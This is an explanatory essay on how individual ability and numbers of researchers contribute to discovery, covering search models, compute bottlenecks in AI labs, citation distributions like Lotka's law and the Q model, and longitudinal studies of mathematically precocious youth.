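In a hypothetical field with 100 undiscovered ideas, senior researchers can find any of them, but juniors can find only the 60 easiest. In one year, each researcher has a 20% chance of finding any given idea within reach, regardless of what the others find. The first senior finds 20 ideas on average. The second also finds 20, but the first finds 4 of the same ones, so the second adds only 16. The third adds about 13, and the tenth fewer than 3.

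The number of new ideas falls exponentially because each researcher finds the same fraction of a shrinking stock. If $h$ is the share of ideas that juniors can reach, $x_S$ and $x_J$ are the years of work by seniors and juniors, and $r_S$ and $r_J$ are the rates at which they search, then

$$\text{share of ideas left} = h\,e^{-r_S x_S - r_J x_J} + (1-h)\,e^{-r_S x_S}$$

The first term covers the easier ideas, which both groups look for. The second covers the harder ones, which only seniors can find.

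| Researchers working for a year | Ideas found by juniors alone | Ideas found by seniors alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 67 |
| 10 | 54 | 89 |
| 50 | 60 | 100 |

Five seniors find more than any number of juniors could.

A senior's apparent advantage over a junior also depends on who has already worked in the field. In an untouched field, a senior finds 20 ideas and a junior 12, so the senior is 1.7 times as productive. After ten juniors have worked there for a year, about 6 easy ideas and 40 hard ones remain. An eleventh junior would then find about 1.3 ideas, while a senior would find about 9, or 7 times as many. Nobody's ability has changed, so a ratio measured between two researchers may not hold in another field, or in the same field a few years later.

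It can still make sense to hire juniors if they cost less. Cunningham and Shetty show that the best plan is to spend on the cheaper searcher up to a fixed amount and to put all further money into the one with the longer reach. If $r_J$ and $r_S$ are now search rates per dollar, the amount to spend on juniors is

$$\bar{x}_J = \frac{1}{r_J}\ln\left(\frac{h\,(r_J - r_S)}{(1-h)\,r_S}\right)$$

This applies when juniors find more ideas per dollar than seniors at the start. If juniors in the example earn a third of a senior's salary, the laboratory should hire about five juniors and then only seniors, however large its budget.

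The exponential decline is in the number of ideas. If we instead measure the percentage by which each researcher reduces the stock of undiscovered ideas, every senior reduces it by 20%, however many people came before. The first junior in an untouched field reduces it by 12%, but one who follows ten other juniors reduces it by less than 3%. The advantage of longer reach therefore still holds by this measure, but the claim that extra people of equal ability add less and less does not.

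In the model, every idea is equally valuable. In practice their value varies, but harder ideas aren't always more valuable. Cunningham and Shetty describe a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One entry cut the time by 21% by introducing Muon, a new method of adjusting a language model during training. Muon came out of original research. Another entry, which mainly combined known techniques, gave a 32% speed-up. Muon may still have been more valuable in the long run, since several developers later used it in far larger models.

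The model also leaves out new ideas that build on old ones. If each hard discovery leads to several easy ones, juniors will still have work to do, and a few good seniors may even increase the number of juniors worth hiring.

### Whether judgement can guide the search

In the apple-picking model, people search at random among the ideas within their reach. But researchers usually try to guess where the good ideas are. Cunningham argues that the value of this judgement depends on how results vary across the space of possible ideas. He pictures the space as a landscape hidden by clouds, where you learn the height of a spot only by testing it.

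If the heights are random, you can't learn anything about one spot by testing another. Even the cleverest researcher can do no better than keep a list of the spots already tested, and progress then depends on how many tests people can run. Cunningham gives the discovery of viruses and planets as examples, since nobody can work out from first principles which ones exist.

If the landscape is rugged, only nearby spots have similar heights. A simple calculation from the nearest tested spots gives the best guess about the height of a new one, so judgement again adds little.

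If the landscape is regular, a pattern connects distant points, and someone who notices it can predict results that others would have to test. Cunningham puts protein folding and the search for candidate drugs in this group, and in his notes he adds optimising algorithms, which is a large part of AI research.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 possible experiments, of which 10 would succeed, and it can run only 10. In a random landscape, it should expect one success, whoever chooses the experiments. In a regular landscape, a researcher who can recognise 50 of the failures in advance would choose from the other 50 and should expect two. Without her, the laboratory would have to run 20 experiments to expect the same result. Hiring more people who can't recognise the failures wouldn't help if it could still run only 10.

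Cunningham classifies fields using examples and doesn't measure how regular they are. But he gives a good reason to doubt that most research is a random search. If it were, a caveman would have been as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer. Much of the apparent difference in researchers' ability may be a difference in what they already know about their field. If so, training could give other researchers some of the best researcher's advantage.

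### Ten experiments

AI laboratories have more ideas than they can test, because large experiments need so much computing power. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives an example of why this favours better researchers. In it, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, while a "merely very good" researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

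The number of experiments is fixed at ten, so a second very good researcher has to share them. If each chooses five, at the same success rate as before, they still get two insights. The laboratory would need 15 experiments, or 50% more compute, to reach three at that rate. A small advantage in research taste can therefore be worth as much as a large amount of computing power. It can also lead to a very large difference in pay, which economists call the superstar effect.

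The example depends on the very good researchers having the same two insights. Suppose instead that two of them study the results of the same ten experiments, and each independently has a 20% chance of noticing what each experiment reveals. Together they should have 3.6 different insights on average, more than the superstar's three. If they notice nearly the same things, the total stays close to two. So several very good researchers can match a superstar when the scarce skill is interpreting results and they think differently, but not when the scarce skill is choosing experiments and they all choose in much the same way.

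More people can also suggest more experiments. The best of twenty proposals is probably better than the best of ten, but the laboratory gains only if someone can tell which proposals are best before running the experiments.

Experiments seem to use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a released product, and 10% on final training runs. This estimate doesn't establish whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

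Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for compute. If companies buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, workers and compute are probably good substitutes. In their first model, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so extra researchers can make up for missing compute fairly easily, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. Their second model counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, which need more compute as those models grow. In that model the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

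The study had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and it relied on guesses for some wages and for the mix of chips each company used. It also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024 and far from the 90% estimate. An error in this ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes over time could distort both results.

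Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as equally good, but ability fits naturally into their second model, which includes a factor $x$ for how many more experiments a company can run by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones. If results from models a thousandth of the full size are reliable, $x$ is 1,000. They hold $x$ constant, but a researcher who could learn the same thing from an experiment half the size would double $x$, which has the same effect as doubling the compute available for experiments. If the elasticity is zero, her skill would raise output even when hiring more people would not.

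Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on labour and compute inconclusive. They suggest experiments that give teams random amounts of each, or, more cheaply, a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Also asking how much more progress they would make with the same number of researchers, but better ones, would help separate quality from quantity.

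### Coordination, diversity and work that divides cleanly

The apple-picking model understates what large groups can achieve because it assumes that researchers never talk to each other. In the example with 100 ideas, ten seniors make 200 finds in a year, but these include only 89 different ideas. If the seniors could divide the search so that no two looked for the same idea, five of them could find all 100. Epoch AI calls the model's assumptions debatable because researchers do coordinate to some extent and differ in their approaches, but it also points out that coordination is harder when a laboratory is short of time.

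Diversity can remove the limit on what weaker researchers find. Suppose each junior can still reach only 60 of the 100 ideas, but a different, random 60. On average, two juniors can reach 84 ideas between them, and five can reach 99. This gain depends on why each junior misses the other 40. If an idea requires knowledge of an unusual field, someone in a varied group may have that knowledge, but if it requires a longer chain of reasoning than any junior can follow, they will all miss it.

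Cunningham expects larger societies to find better designs because they have more variation to learn from and can organise exploration on a larger scale. But people who can see each other's choices tend to copy whatever seems to work. He imagines a million farmers all growing crops the same way, when everyone would gain if a few experimented. A large research field gets the benefit of its size only if someone pays people to try different things.

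*The Simple Economics of Discovery* (Banchio and Carnehl, 2026) makes the most detailed case for spreading ability across researchers. In its model, a discovery requires an idea and a method that fit together. Edison knew what kind of lamp he wanted and tried 6,000 variations to find a way to make it. The inventor of the laser had a method but no clear use for it. Each researcher has limited time to divide between exploring ideas and mastering methods. Two researchers with different strengths can specialise, which makes them more likely to reach a discovery together than if each tried to do both.

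Replacing a weak researcher with a strong one helps a team of two less when the other member is already strong. Suppose two strong researchers have a 70% chance of making a discovery together, a strong and a weak researcher 55%, and two weak researchers 30%. One strong team and one weak team would make 1.0 discoveries on average, while two mixed teams would make 1.1. Strong researchers still prefer to work together, so Banchio and Carnehl expect them to team up with each other even though mixed teams would make more discoveries in total.

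Kremer's O-ring model, in which skills multiply, also predicts that strong people will work together, but in that model grouping them maximises total output. The difference arises partly because Banchio and Carnehl give every discovery the same value, so a second strong researcher can make a discovery more likely but not more valuable. Their result therefore suits a field with many separate problems of similar importance better than one that depends on a single breakthrough.

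Extra people also take time to manage. In Banchio and Carnehl's model, a lead researcher gives up part of her own working time when she hires someone. If managing a new colleague takes one day a week, and he would achieve less in a whole week than she does in that day, hiring him reduces the team's output. When she does hire, the best choice is the candidate with the greatest advantage in the methods that she herself would otherwise have to work on.

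Numbers work best when the work divides cleanly and every piece counts, as when a laboratory has 1,000 samples to measure.

| Condition | Favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every result counts and the work divides cleanly | Numbers | Output grows in proportion to the work done |
| Only the best result counts, and attempts follow a bell curve | Numbers at first, then quality | Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less |
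| A few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest | Numbers | Further attempts continue to find much better ideas |
| All the weaker researchers miss the same hard ideas | Quality | More people search the same easy ones |
| Weaker researchers miss different ideas | Numbers | Together they can reach nearly everything |
| Nobody can predict results without testing | Neither | Progress depends on the number of tests |
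| Earlier results help predict new ones | Quality | Good judgement avoids failed experiments |
| Experiments are scarce and researchers would choose similar ones | Quality | Extra people share the same few experiments |
| Researchers can divide up the field | Numbers | They avoid duplicating work |
| New researchers need a lot of supervision | Quality | Managing them takes time from the ablest people |

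## What publication and citation records show

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. He found that the number of authors falls roughly with the square of the number of papers:

$$A_n \approx \frac{A_1}{n^2}$$

Here $A_n$ is the number of authors with $n$ papers. For every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 have two papers and one has ten. This rule is now called Lotka's law. If it held exactly and nobody published more than 100 papers, about 60% of authors would have only one paper, and the most prolific 1% would write about 19% of all papers.

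Lotka's law doesn't show whether science needs the other 99%. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole called this the Ortega hypothesis, and in 1972 they tested it in physics by looking at whom leading papers cite. If breakthroughs depend on average scientists' work, leading papers should cite that work often. They found that these papers mostly cited a small group of physicists who were already prominent, and suggested that physics might advance just as fast with fewer people.

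The Coles' test could detect only the help that authors acknowledged. A physicist who relies on a hundred routine measurements may cite only the review that collects them, so the review's author gets the credit. When two papers make the same point, she may cite the one by the more famous author. Their result is good evidence that the direct sources of leading papers are concentrated, but weak evidence about what would happen if everyone else stopped working.

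### The share of the top 1%

Daniel and Todd collected figures on how unequal output is in many occupations. They calculated most of the figures for science from fitted curves rather than raw counts.

| Output | People included | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity | Founders of Y Combinator companies | not given | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | Authors with at least six weeks on it | 68% | 46% |
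| Citations of papers in *Nature*, split between coauthors | Scientists with roughly above-average citations of this kind | 51% | 26% |
| Papers in *Nature*, split between coauthors | Scientists with the equivalent of at least one solo paper | 38% | 14% |
| Career citations | Scientists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
| Career papers | Scientists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% |

Much of the variation in measured inequality within science comes from which scientists are counted. Lotka included authors who published once and never again. The career figures cover only scientists who kept publishing for decades, which leaves out the people with the fewest publications and lowers the top 1%'s share. Authors in *Nature* are a highly selected group, yet their output is more unequal than that of long-career scientists in general. Daniel and Todd suspect that this is common in elite groups, because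 success has had more chances to lead to further success. If so, researchers at a leading AI laboratory might differ more in output than those in a typical university department, but Daniel and Todd don't know how widely the pattern holds.

Daniel and Todd also compare scientists with cooks and workers in similar jobs. They report that the top 1% of these workers produce 3.7% of the total, almost as much as the 4.0% for scientists' papers. The 3.7% figure seems to be wrong. The same review puts the standard deviation of output in these jobs at 32% of the average, and a bell curve with that spread gives the top 1% only about 1.9%. The figure for mail carriers is also about twice what it should be, 3.0% instead of 1.5%. Daniel and Todd warn that they didn't check their spreadsheets thoroughly. With the correction, the top 1% of scientists produce about twice as large a share of the total in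 their field as the top 1% of cooks and similar workers do in theirs.

Readers of the review objected to the term "heavy-tailed" because in many log-normal distributions the top 1% account for very little of the total. Todd had argued in the discussion that multiplying two traits, such as intelligence and effort, can produce heavy tails. One reader replied that if both traits have the average and spread of IQ scores, the top 1% account for only 1.6% of the total. Another thought the contrast between scientists and cooks came from the product rather than the difficulty of the job, since any number of people can read the same paper but a cook can feed only a limited number.

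Daniel and Todd mainly warn that even when output is very unequal and a test predicts it, the differences in expected output may be small. Suppose an investor's test separates founders with a 2% chance of building a billion-dollar company from founders with a 1% chance. A few founders will end up with nearly all the money, but founders in the first group can be expected to make only twice as much on average as those in the second. Daniel and Todd still guess that predictable differences are often large in complex work, though the review made them slightly less confident of this, and they think common arguments for it are too quick.

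### The Q model

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate the part of a scientist's record that stays with her from the part that changes from paper to paper. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), they proposed that

$$c_{i\alpha} = Q_i \, p_\alpha$$

where $c_{i\alpha}$ is the number of citations that paper $\alpha$ by scientist $i$ receives within ten years. $Q_i$ is a personal factor that stays constant throughout her career. The other factor, $p_\alpha$, stands for luck, and each paper gets a new draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone.

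According to Daniel and Todd, Sinatra and colleagues' main data were more than 450,000 papers published in the *Physical Review* journals from 1893 to 2010. The researchers kept only scientists who had published over at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years, which left 2,887 people. The researchers also checked their general conclusions in chemistry, biology, neuroscience, ecology, economics and cognitive science, but not in computer science.

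In these careers, a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be her first, her last or any other. A scientist who publishes most of her papers in her thirties will therefore probably publish her most cited one then too, even if her research ability never changes. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern in other creative work, including films and music.

To estimate $Q$, one averages the logarithms of the citations to a scientist's papers. *Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to measure and predict scientists' influence, gives the formula as

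$$Q_i = e^{\langle \ln c_{i\alpha} \rangle - \mu_p}$$

where the angle brackets mean the average over her papers, and $\mu_p$ is the average logarithm of luck, about 0.92 in the physics data. A scientist with 20 papers that each have 10 citations gets a $Q$ of about 4.0, compared with a median of about 2.5. If one of those papers had 1,000 citations instead, her total would rise from 200 to 1,190, but her $Q$ would rise only to 5.0. *Success and luck in creative careers* finds that one-hit wonders usually have a low $Q$ for this reason.

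Daniel and Todd used the fitted model to calculate how unequal each quantity is.

| Quantity | Share of the top 1% | 99th percentile compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, for a single paper | 8.7% | 9.4 times |
| Number of papers | 4.0% | 3.8 times |
| Personal factor $Q$ | 3.1% | 2.9 times |
| Career citations | 7.2% | 7.5 times |

Luck, paper counts and $Q$ are log-normal in the model, so these shares also determine how much each varies. $Q$ accounts for only about 18% of the variance in the logarithm of a single paper's citations, and luck for the rest. Over a career, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so luck accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the logarithm of total citations, while $Q$ accounts for about 28% and the number of papers for about 44%. The rest arises because scientists with a high $Q$ also tend to publish more.

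On these figures, the number of papers a scientist publishes matters more to differences in career citations than $Q$ does, although Daniel and Todd attribute those differences primarily to $Q$. The number of papers may partly reflect ability, but it also depends on how many students and collaborators the scientist has.

In the model, a physicist whose $Q$ is one SD above the average receives roughly 1.6 times as many citations per paper. This figure is modest, but it only covers people who had already lasted at least 20 years in physics. Differences among everyone who starts a doctorate may be larger.

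The criticism of "heavy-tailed" also applies to Daniel and Todd's conclusion, drawn from the Q model, that predictable performance in science is heavy-tailed. A log-normal $Q$ meets the mathematical definition, but if a funder could observe $Q$ perfectly and backed the top 1% of scientists, those scientists' papers would receive about 3.1 times as many citations as the average scientist's.

A funder has to estimate $Q$ from past papers. Sinatra and colleagues used a scientist's first 20 or 50 papers to forecast her h-index, the largest number $h$ such that she has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. Part of this is easy to forecast, because her old papers keep collecting citations whatever she does next. Daniel and Todd think one can estimate $Q$ about 15 years into a career. That would help a university appointing a professor, but would be little use to an AI laboratory hiring new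 graduates.

### What the personal factor includes

$Q$ includes anything that raises the citations of all of a scientist's papers. If papers in her branch of physics normally receive twice as many citations as papers elsewhere, her $Q$ is twice as high. A post at a famous university could also raise it. The luck term covers anything that differs between her papers, such as how well she chose each question, so uneven judgement would look like variable luck.

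The random position of scientists' best papers counts against the rival explanation that growing fame is the main cause of citations. If it were, those papers would tend to come late in scientists' careers. The finding doesn't rule out an advantage that a scientist gains early and keeps.

$Q$ may not be entirely constant. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies the model so that a person's $Q$ rises for a time, during a hot streak. The evidence is that a scientist's two most cited papers tend to appear closer together than they would if each paper were an independent draw. A hot streak can start at any point in a career, so this finding is compatible with the random position of the best paper. It suggests that the same person can be noticeably more productive in some circumstances than in others.

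*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) raises a more basic objection, arguing that an upgraded version of an older model can explain the findings of Sinatra and colleagues without any differences in talent. The older model assumes that a scientist who writes a paper picks several earlier papers at random, cites them, and copies some of their references. Papers that already have many citations appear in more reference lists, so other scientists copy them more often, whatever their quality. The findings of Sinatra and colleagues contradict this original version. If the upgraded version does explain them, the success of the Q model shows that scientists' records differ persistently, but not that ability causes the difference.

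### The dispute over power laws

Lotka's law is a power law, meaning that each time the number of papers doubles, the number of authors who wrote that many falls by the same factor. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that individual performance in general follows a power law and that employers are wrong to assume a bell curve. Their largest sample covered 490,185 researchers in 54 academic fields who had published in one of their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. A power law fitted the number of papers per author better than a bell curve in every field. In agriculture, for example, a bell curve predicted about 35 authors with ten or more papers, but there were 460.

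O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the power law with a bell curve, which was a weak alternative. The 3,597 authors in computer science averaged 1.45 papers each, with an SD of 1.11. A bell curve with those values would give almost 10% of them a negative number of papers. O'Boyle and Aguinis showed convincingly that the bell curve is wrong for these counts, but other skewed curves might have fitted better than the power law.

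Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme inequality might come from the choice of measures. They listed seven conditions that a measure must meet before it can reveal how job performance is distributed. For example, O'Boyle and Aguinis cited the career points of National Basketball Association players as an example of unequal output. Beck and colleagues looked at points per minute on court instead, and Daniel and Todd list the result among their examples of distributions without a heavy tail. Good players get more minutes and longer careers, so players' totals differ more than their scoring rates. Similarly, a slightly better researcher may get more students and equipment, and her publication count would then exaggerate how much better she is.

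Aguinis later helped revise the original claim. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven kinds of curve on 229 samples with about 625,000 people. In 75% of the samples, the best-fitting curve had a tail that shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law's. *Gender Productivity Gap Among Star Performers in STEM and Other Scientific Fields* (Aguinis, Ji and Joo) found a curve of this type in the output of researchers in mathematics, genetics and two branches of psychology.

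Joo and colleagues interpret each shape as a sign of how the inequality arose. An exponential tail would mean that some people produce output at a faster steady rate. A log-normal would mean that past output makes future output grow faster, and a pure power law would mean that a few people have sudden, enormous jumps in output. This matters for hiring because a steady rate is easier to predict than a jump. But several processes can produce the same shape, so the shape alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

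Citation counts don't support a universal power law either. *Distribution of Asympotic Number of Citations for Researchers and Departments Are Lognormal* (2015) reports a lognormal distribution instead. In *Power laws in citation distributions*, Brzezinski (2014) looked at citations to individual papers. He included only the most highly cited papers and still rejected a power law in about half of the fields he examined.

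In a 2026 study, *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis counted the US National Science Foundation awards received by 1,323 computer science faculty. The median was 8 awards and the highest was 79. They fitted three curves to the upper part of the distribution, which included 1,071 people. A log-normal curve fitted best, and the data clearly ruled out a power law. The data came close to ruling out the third curve, which has a thinner tail and assumes that past success gives no advantage, but did not.

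Zhukov and colleagues regard the log-normal distribution as a sign of fairly open competition, in which skill has repeated chances to accumulate. This is speculative for the reasons above. Grants are also funding for research, not research output. The study still gives some reason to expect that computer scientists' records resemble those of other scientists, with large differences between people but no tiny group that accounts for nearly everything.

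The choice of curve matters most when estimating how far the very top scientists stand above the rest. In the log-normal model of career citations, the scientist at the 99th percentile has 7.5 times the median, and the scientist at the 99.99th has 25 times. In a power law fitted by earlier researchers to citations of *Nature* papers, the corresponding multiples are 16 and 400. Daniel and Todd advise against trusting such extrapolations, because the two curves are hard to tell apart in the range where there are data. A claim that one researcher in 10,000 is worth hundreds of ordinary ones may therefore depend more on the choice of curve than on observations of actual researchers.

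### Strong and weak coauthors

By the 2010s only about 7% of computer science papers had a single author. If two scientists write a paper together, its citations alone don't show how much each contributed. But scientists often work with different people on different papers, which makes it possible to jointly estimate each scientist's impact and how coauthors' impacts combine.

*Decoding Teams* (Jones and Ahmadpoor, 2019) estimated how team members' individual impact combines in science and patenting. A team's impact usually lies near the harmonic mean of its members' individual impact, so it depends more on lower-impact members than on higher-impact ones. Jones later used the paper's estimate of $\theta$, about $-1$, in his model of research tasks.

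Suppose one author's individual level is 10 citations per paper and the other's is 40. Their joint paper should get 25 citations if the two levels average out, 10 if the weaker author sets the limit, and 16 if the harmonic mean applies. In the harmonic mean case, replacing the weaker author with someone at 20 would raise the expected number to about 27, while replacing the stronger author with someone at 80 would raise it only to about 18.

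The Marginal Revolution blog post *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019) linked the study's result to the O-ring model. A weak member lowers team output disproportionately under both the O-ring model and the harmonic mean, but only the harmonic mean makes doubling the weaker author's level raise output more than doubling the stronger author's, as a bottleneck model predicts.

Two other findings support the estimates. People with similar impact tend to work together in every field of science and patenting, as Kremer's model predicts. The individual scores also predict the success of later papers and patents better than existing measures do, and they identify members of the US National Academy of Sciences more accurately. Election to the Academy isn't an independent test of quality, though, because citations may also influence the electors.

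The results could also arise without any bottleneck. A professor might keep her most promising projects for collaborations with other professors and give safer ones to her students. Her papers with lower-impact coauthors would then receive fewer citations because of the projects, even if the students did excellent work. An experiment with randomly assigned coauthors could separate these explanations, but publication records can't. The scores also don't show whether the weaker author lacks a skill, or which one.

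If the harmonic mean does describe how teams work, estimates of $Q$ will be higher for a scientist with strong colleagues than for an equally good one with weak colleagues, because they do not adjust for coauthors. In that case, an AI laboratory might also gain less by adding a star to a team with one weak essential member than by replacing that member.

### What citations miss in AI research

The samples above fit AI research poorly. O'Boyle and Aguinis included computer science and robotics, but they counted journal papers, and machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Their data also end in 2009, before the methods behind today's language models existed.

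Commercial secrecy is a larger problem. A researcher who leaves a university for an AI laboratory may stop publishing just as she begins her most valuable work, and her record would show a collapse in output. Laboratories have the strongest reason to keep a method secret when it gives them an advantage over competitors, so their published papers are unlikely to be a fair sample of their staff's work. The missing work could make the best researchers look either more or less exceptional than they are.

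Authorship is also harder to interpret. A report on a large language model may list hundreds of people, and each of them can count all its citations, whether they designed the training method or ran one of the tests. Someone who finds a fault that would have wasted a month of computing may not write a paper about it.

Comparing alignment with capabilities research by citations would also be misleading. Two equally able authors could have very different citation totals simply because one's papers interest a few hundred alignment researchers and the other's interest 100,000 people in machine learning.

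The contest to train a small language model quickly measures each entry by how much training time it saves, so an improvement can count even if nobody has cited it. Laboratories could keep similar records of their own experiments and check whether the same people keep finding the largest improvements. They would also have to record how much compute each person used, because otherwise the people with the most compute might appear to be the most able.

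## What early test scores predict about later research

To find out how much of the difference in output was predictable, researchers have to measure people before they produce anything. Several studies tested mathematically able teenagers and then counted their doctorates, papers, patents and prizes over the following decades. Unlike citations, a score from age 13 can't be a result of later fame, a well-known employer or a large computing budget, though it may partly reflect good schools and practice.

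### Giving 13-year-olds a university entrance test

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. The most able children all scored near the top of ordinary school tests, so those scores couldn't be used to distinguish between them. The study instead invited pupils who had scored in the top 3% on a school test to take the SAT, the American university entrance test, at 12 or 13, four or five years earlier than usual. Few had studied algebra, so they had to work out for themselves much of what older students had learned in class.

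*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that a maths score of 390 put a child of that age in roughly the top 1 in 100, a score of 500 in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. The study recruited one cohort at each level, also admitting children with equally rare verbal scores, and followed them to about age 33. The table gives the results for men, and its third row includes only those who scored at least 700 in maths.

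| Level at age 12 or 13 | Men followed | Any doctorate | Doctorate in maths, computing, engineering or physical science | Doctorate in computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 840 | 26% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 403 | 31% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 269 | 50% | 28.0% | 5.5% |

About 1% of Americans earn a doctorate, counting law and medical degrees. Among women, the share with a doctorate rose from 21% to 32% to 60% across three groups, but the last group had only 24 members.

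The study recruited the third cohort about a decade after the first, so some of the increase, especially in computer science, may reflect changes over that decade. To rule this out, Lubinski, Benbow and Jonathan Wai compared the top and bottom quarters by maths score within each of the first two cohorts. The top quarter had averaged 620 and the bottom quarter 455, though nearly everyone was in the top 1% of the population. The top quarter earned more doctorates and patents, and more of them had tenure at a leading American university. In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow ranked over 2,300 members by their combined maths and verbal scores and found similar differences in doctorates, scientific publications and patents.

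Even among the highest scorers, most people didn't become researchers. Of 320 people with a maths or verbal score in the top 1 in 10,000, 24% had published a peer-reviewed paper and 15% held a patent. Only about 1% of the general population has done either. These rates also varied between groups with equally rare scores. In a similar group of 259 people recruited by Duke University, 39% had published a paper and 9% held a patent.

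A two-hour test at 13 identified future professors about as well as admission to an elite graduate department did ten years later. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 graduate students at top-ranked American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally likely to have won posts at leading universities. More of the graduate students held patents (26.6%, against 19.0% of the top scorers who had qualified through maths), perhaps because they had all chosen technical fields.

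High scorers also received opportunities that others did not. Some took summer courses that covered a year of school chemistry or mathematics in three weeks, and some skipped a grade. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2012) matched 363 grade skippers with 657 similar students who hadn't skipped. The skippers published earlier and had collected more citations by age 50. They may already have been more ambitious, but if skipping a grade helped, then part of the link between test scores and later achievement comes from what schools did for high scorers.

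### People with the same degree

A test could also predict research output simply because high scorers get into graduate school, where people learn to do research. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) checked this with 1,586 members of the precocious youth cohorts. The study grouped them by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate) and counted who had a patent or a scientific publication more than 25 years after the test. Within each group, people with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have one.

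Access to a doctorate therefore can't be the whole explanation. The comparison may even understate the effect of ability, because people who complete a doctorate despite a lower score probably have other strengths, such as persistence. However, the comparison counts one minor paper the same as a hundred important ones, so it shows that the score predicts whether people with equal degrees produce anything, but provides little evidence about how much they produce.

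### The threshold hypothesis and range restriction

Many psychologists have believed that ability stops mattering above a certain level. In some versions of this threshold hypothesis, further ability is useless, and in others it does harm. In 2005, 79 scientists and university administrators signed a letter in *Science* claiming there was little evidence that the very highest test scorers had more successful scientific careers.

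One reason for the belief is range restriction: a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample has a similar score. On a bell curve, the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135, and nine in ten of its members score below about 146. The SD of IQ within this group is less than 5 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. If $\rho$ is the correlation in the population and $u$ is the group's SD divided by the population's, the correlation within the group is

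$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

For the top 1%, $u$ is about 0.31, so a correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.18. A lab that hired only from this group would find that scores barely predict who does well, and might wrongly conclude that ability doesn't matter. The formula assumes that an extra IQ point is worth as much at the top as anywhere else.

Hiring on several criteria makes this worse. Suppose a laboratory accepts anyone whose test score and past research are together good enough. The people it hires despite low scores have the best research records, so within the laboratory low scorers may do as well as or better than high scorers.

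Lubinski and Benbow therefore set four conditions for a fair test of the threshold: an exam hard enough to separate people within the top 1%, a large sample, outcomes that few people achieve, and enough years for careers to develop. The precocious youth cohorts meet all four, and their results contradict the claim that ability stops mattering at the top 1%. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the wider research on creativity. Several studies that reported a threshold were small, and they disagreed about where it lay, while several larger studies found none. J. P. Guilford, the psychologist usually credited with the idea, couldn't confirm it either.

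Even if there is no threshold above which extra ability stops helping, each additional SD may not help equally. On a bell curve, children in the top 1 in 200 average 2.9 SD above the mean, and those in the top 1 in 10,000 average 4.0. The share with a doctorate is 30% in the first group and 50% in the second, a 1.7-fold increase for a difference of about 1.1 SD. Doctorates are also a poor measure for detecting very large returns to ability, because the share can't exceed 100%.

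In less selected samples, Wai and Brown cite a correlation of only 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science. In the earlier example, where the top 1% of researchers held 30% of citations, a correlation of 0.5 between ability and the logarithm of citations gave a multiplier of about 2.5 per SD of ability. A correlation of 0.19 would give about 1.4. The true correlation is probably higher than 0.19, because most of the studies used a questionnaire in which people reported their own achievements, and measurement error weakens correlations.

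### Olympiad scores and mathematical research

Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad are a measure closer to research. Each country sends up to six school students to attempt six new problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000, and counted their mathematical papers and citations up to 2015. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. About 22% of participants went on to a doctorate in mathematics. 80,000 Hours considers the link between these scores and later publications some of the clearest evidence that large differences in scientific output are partly predictable.

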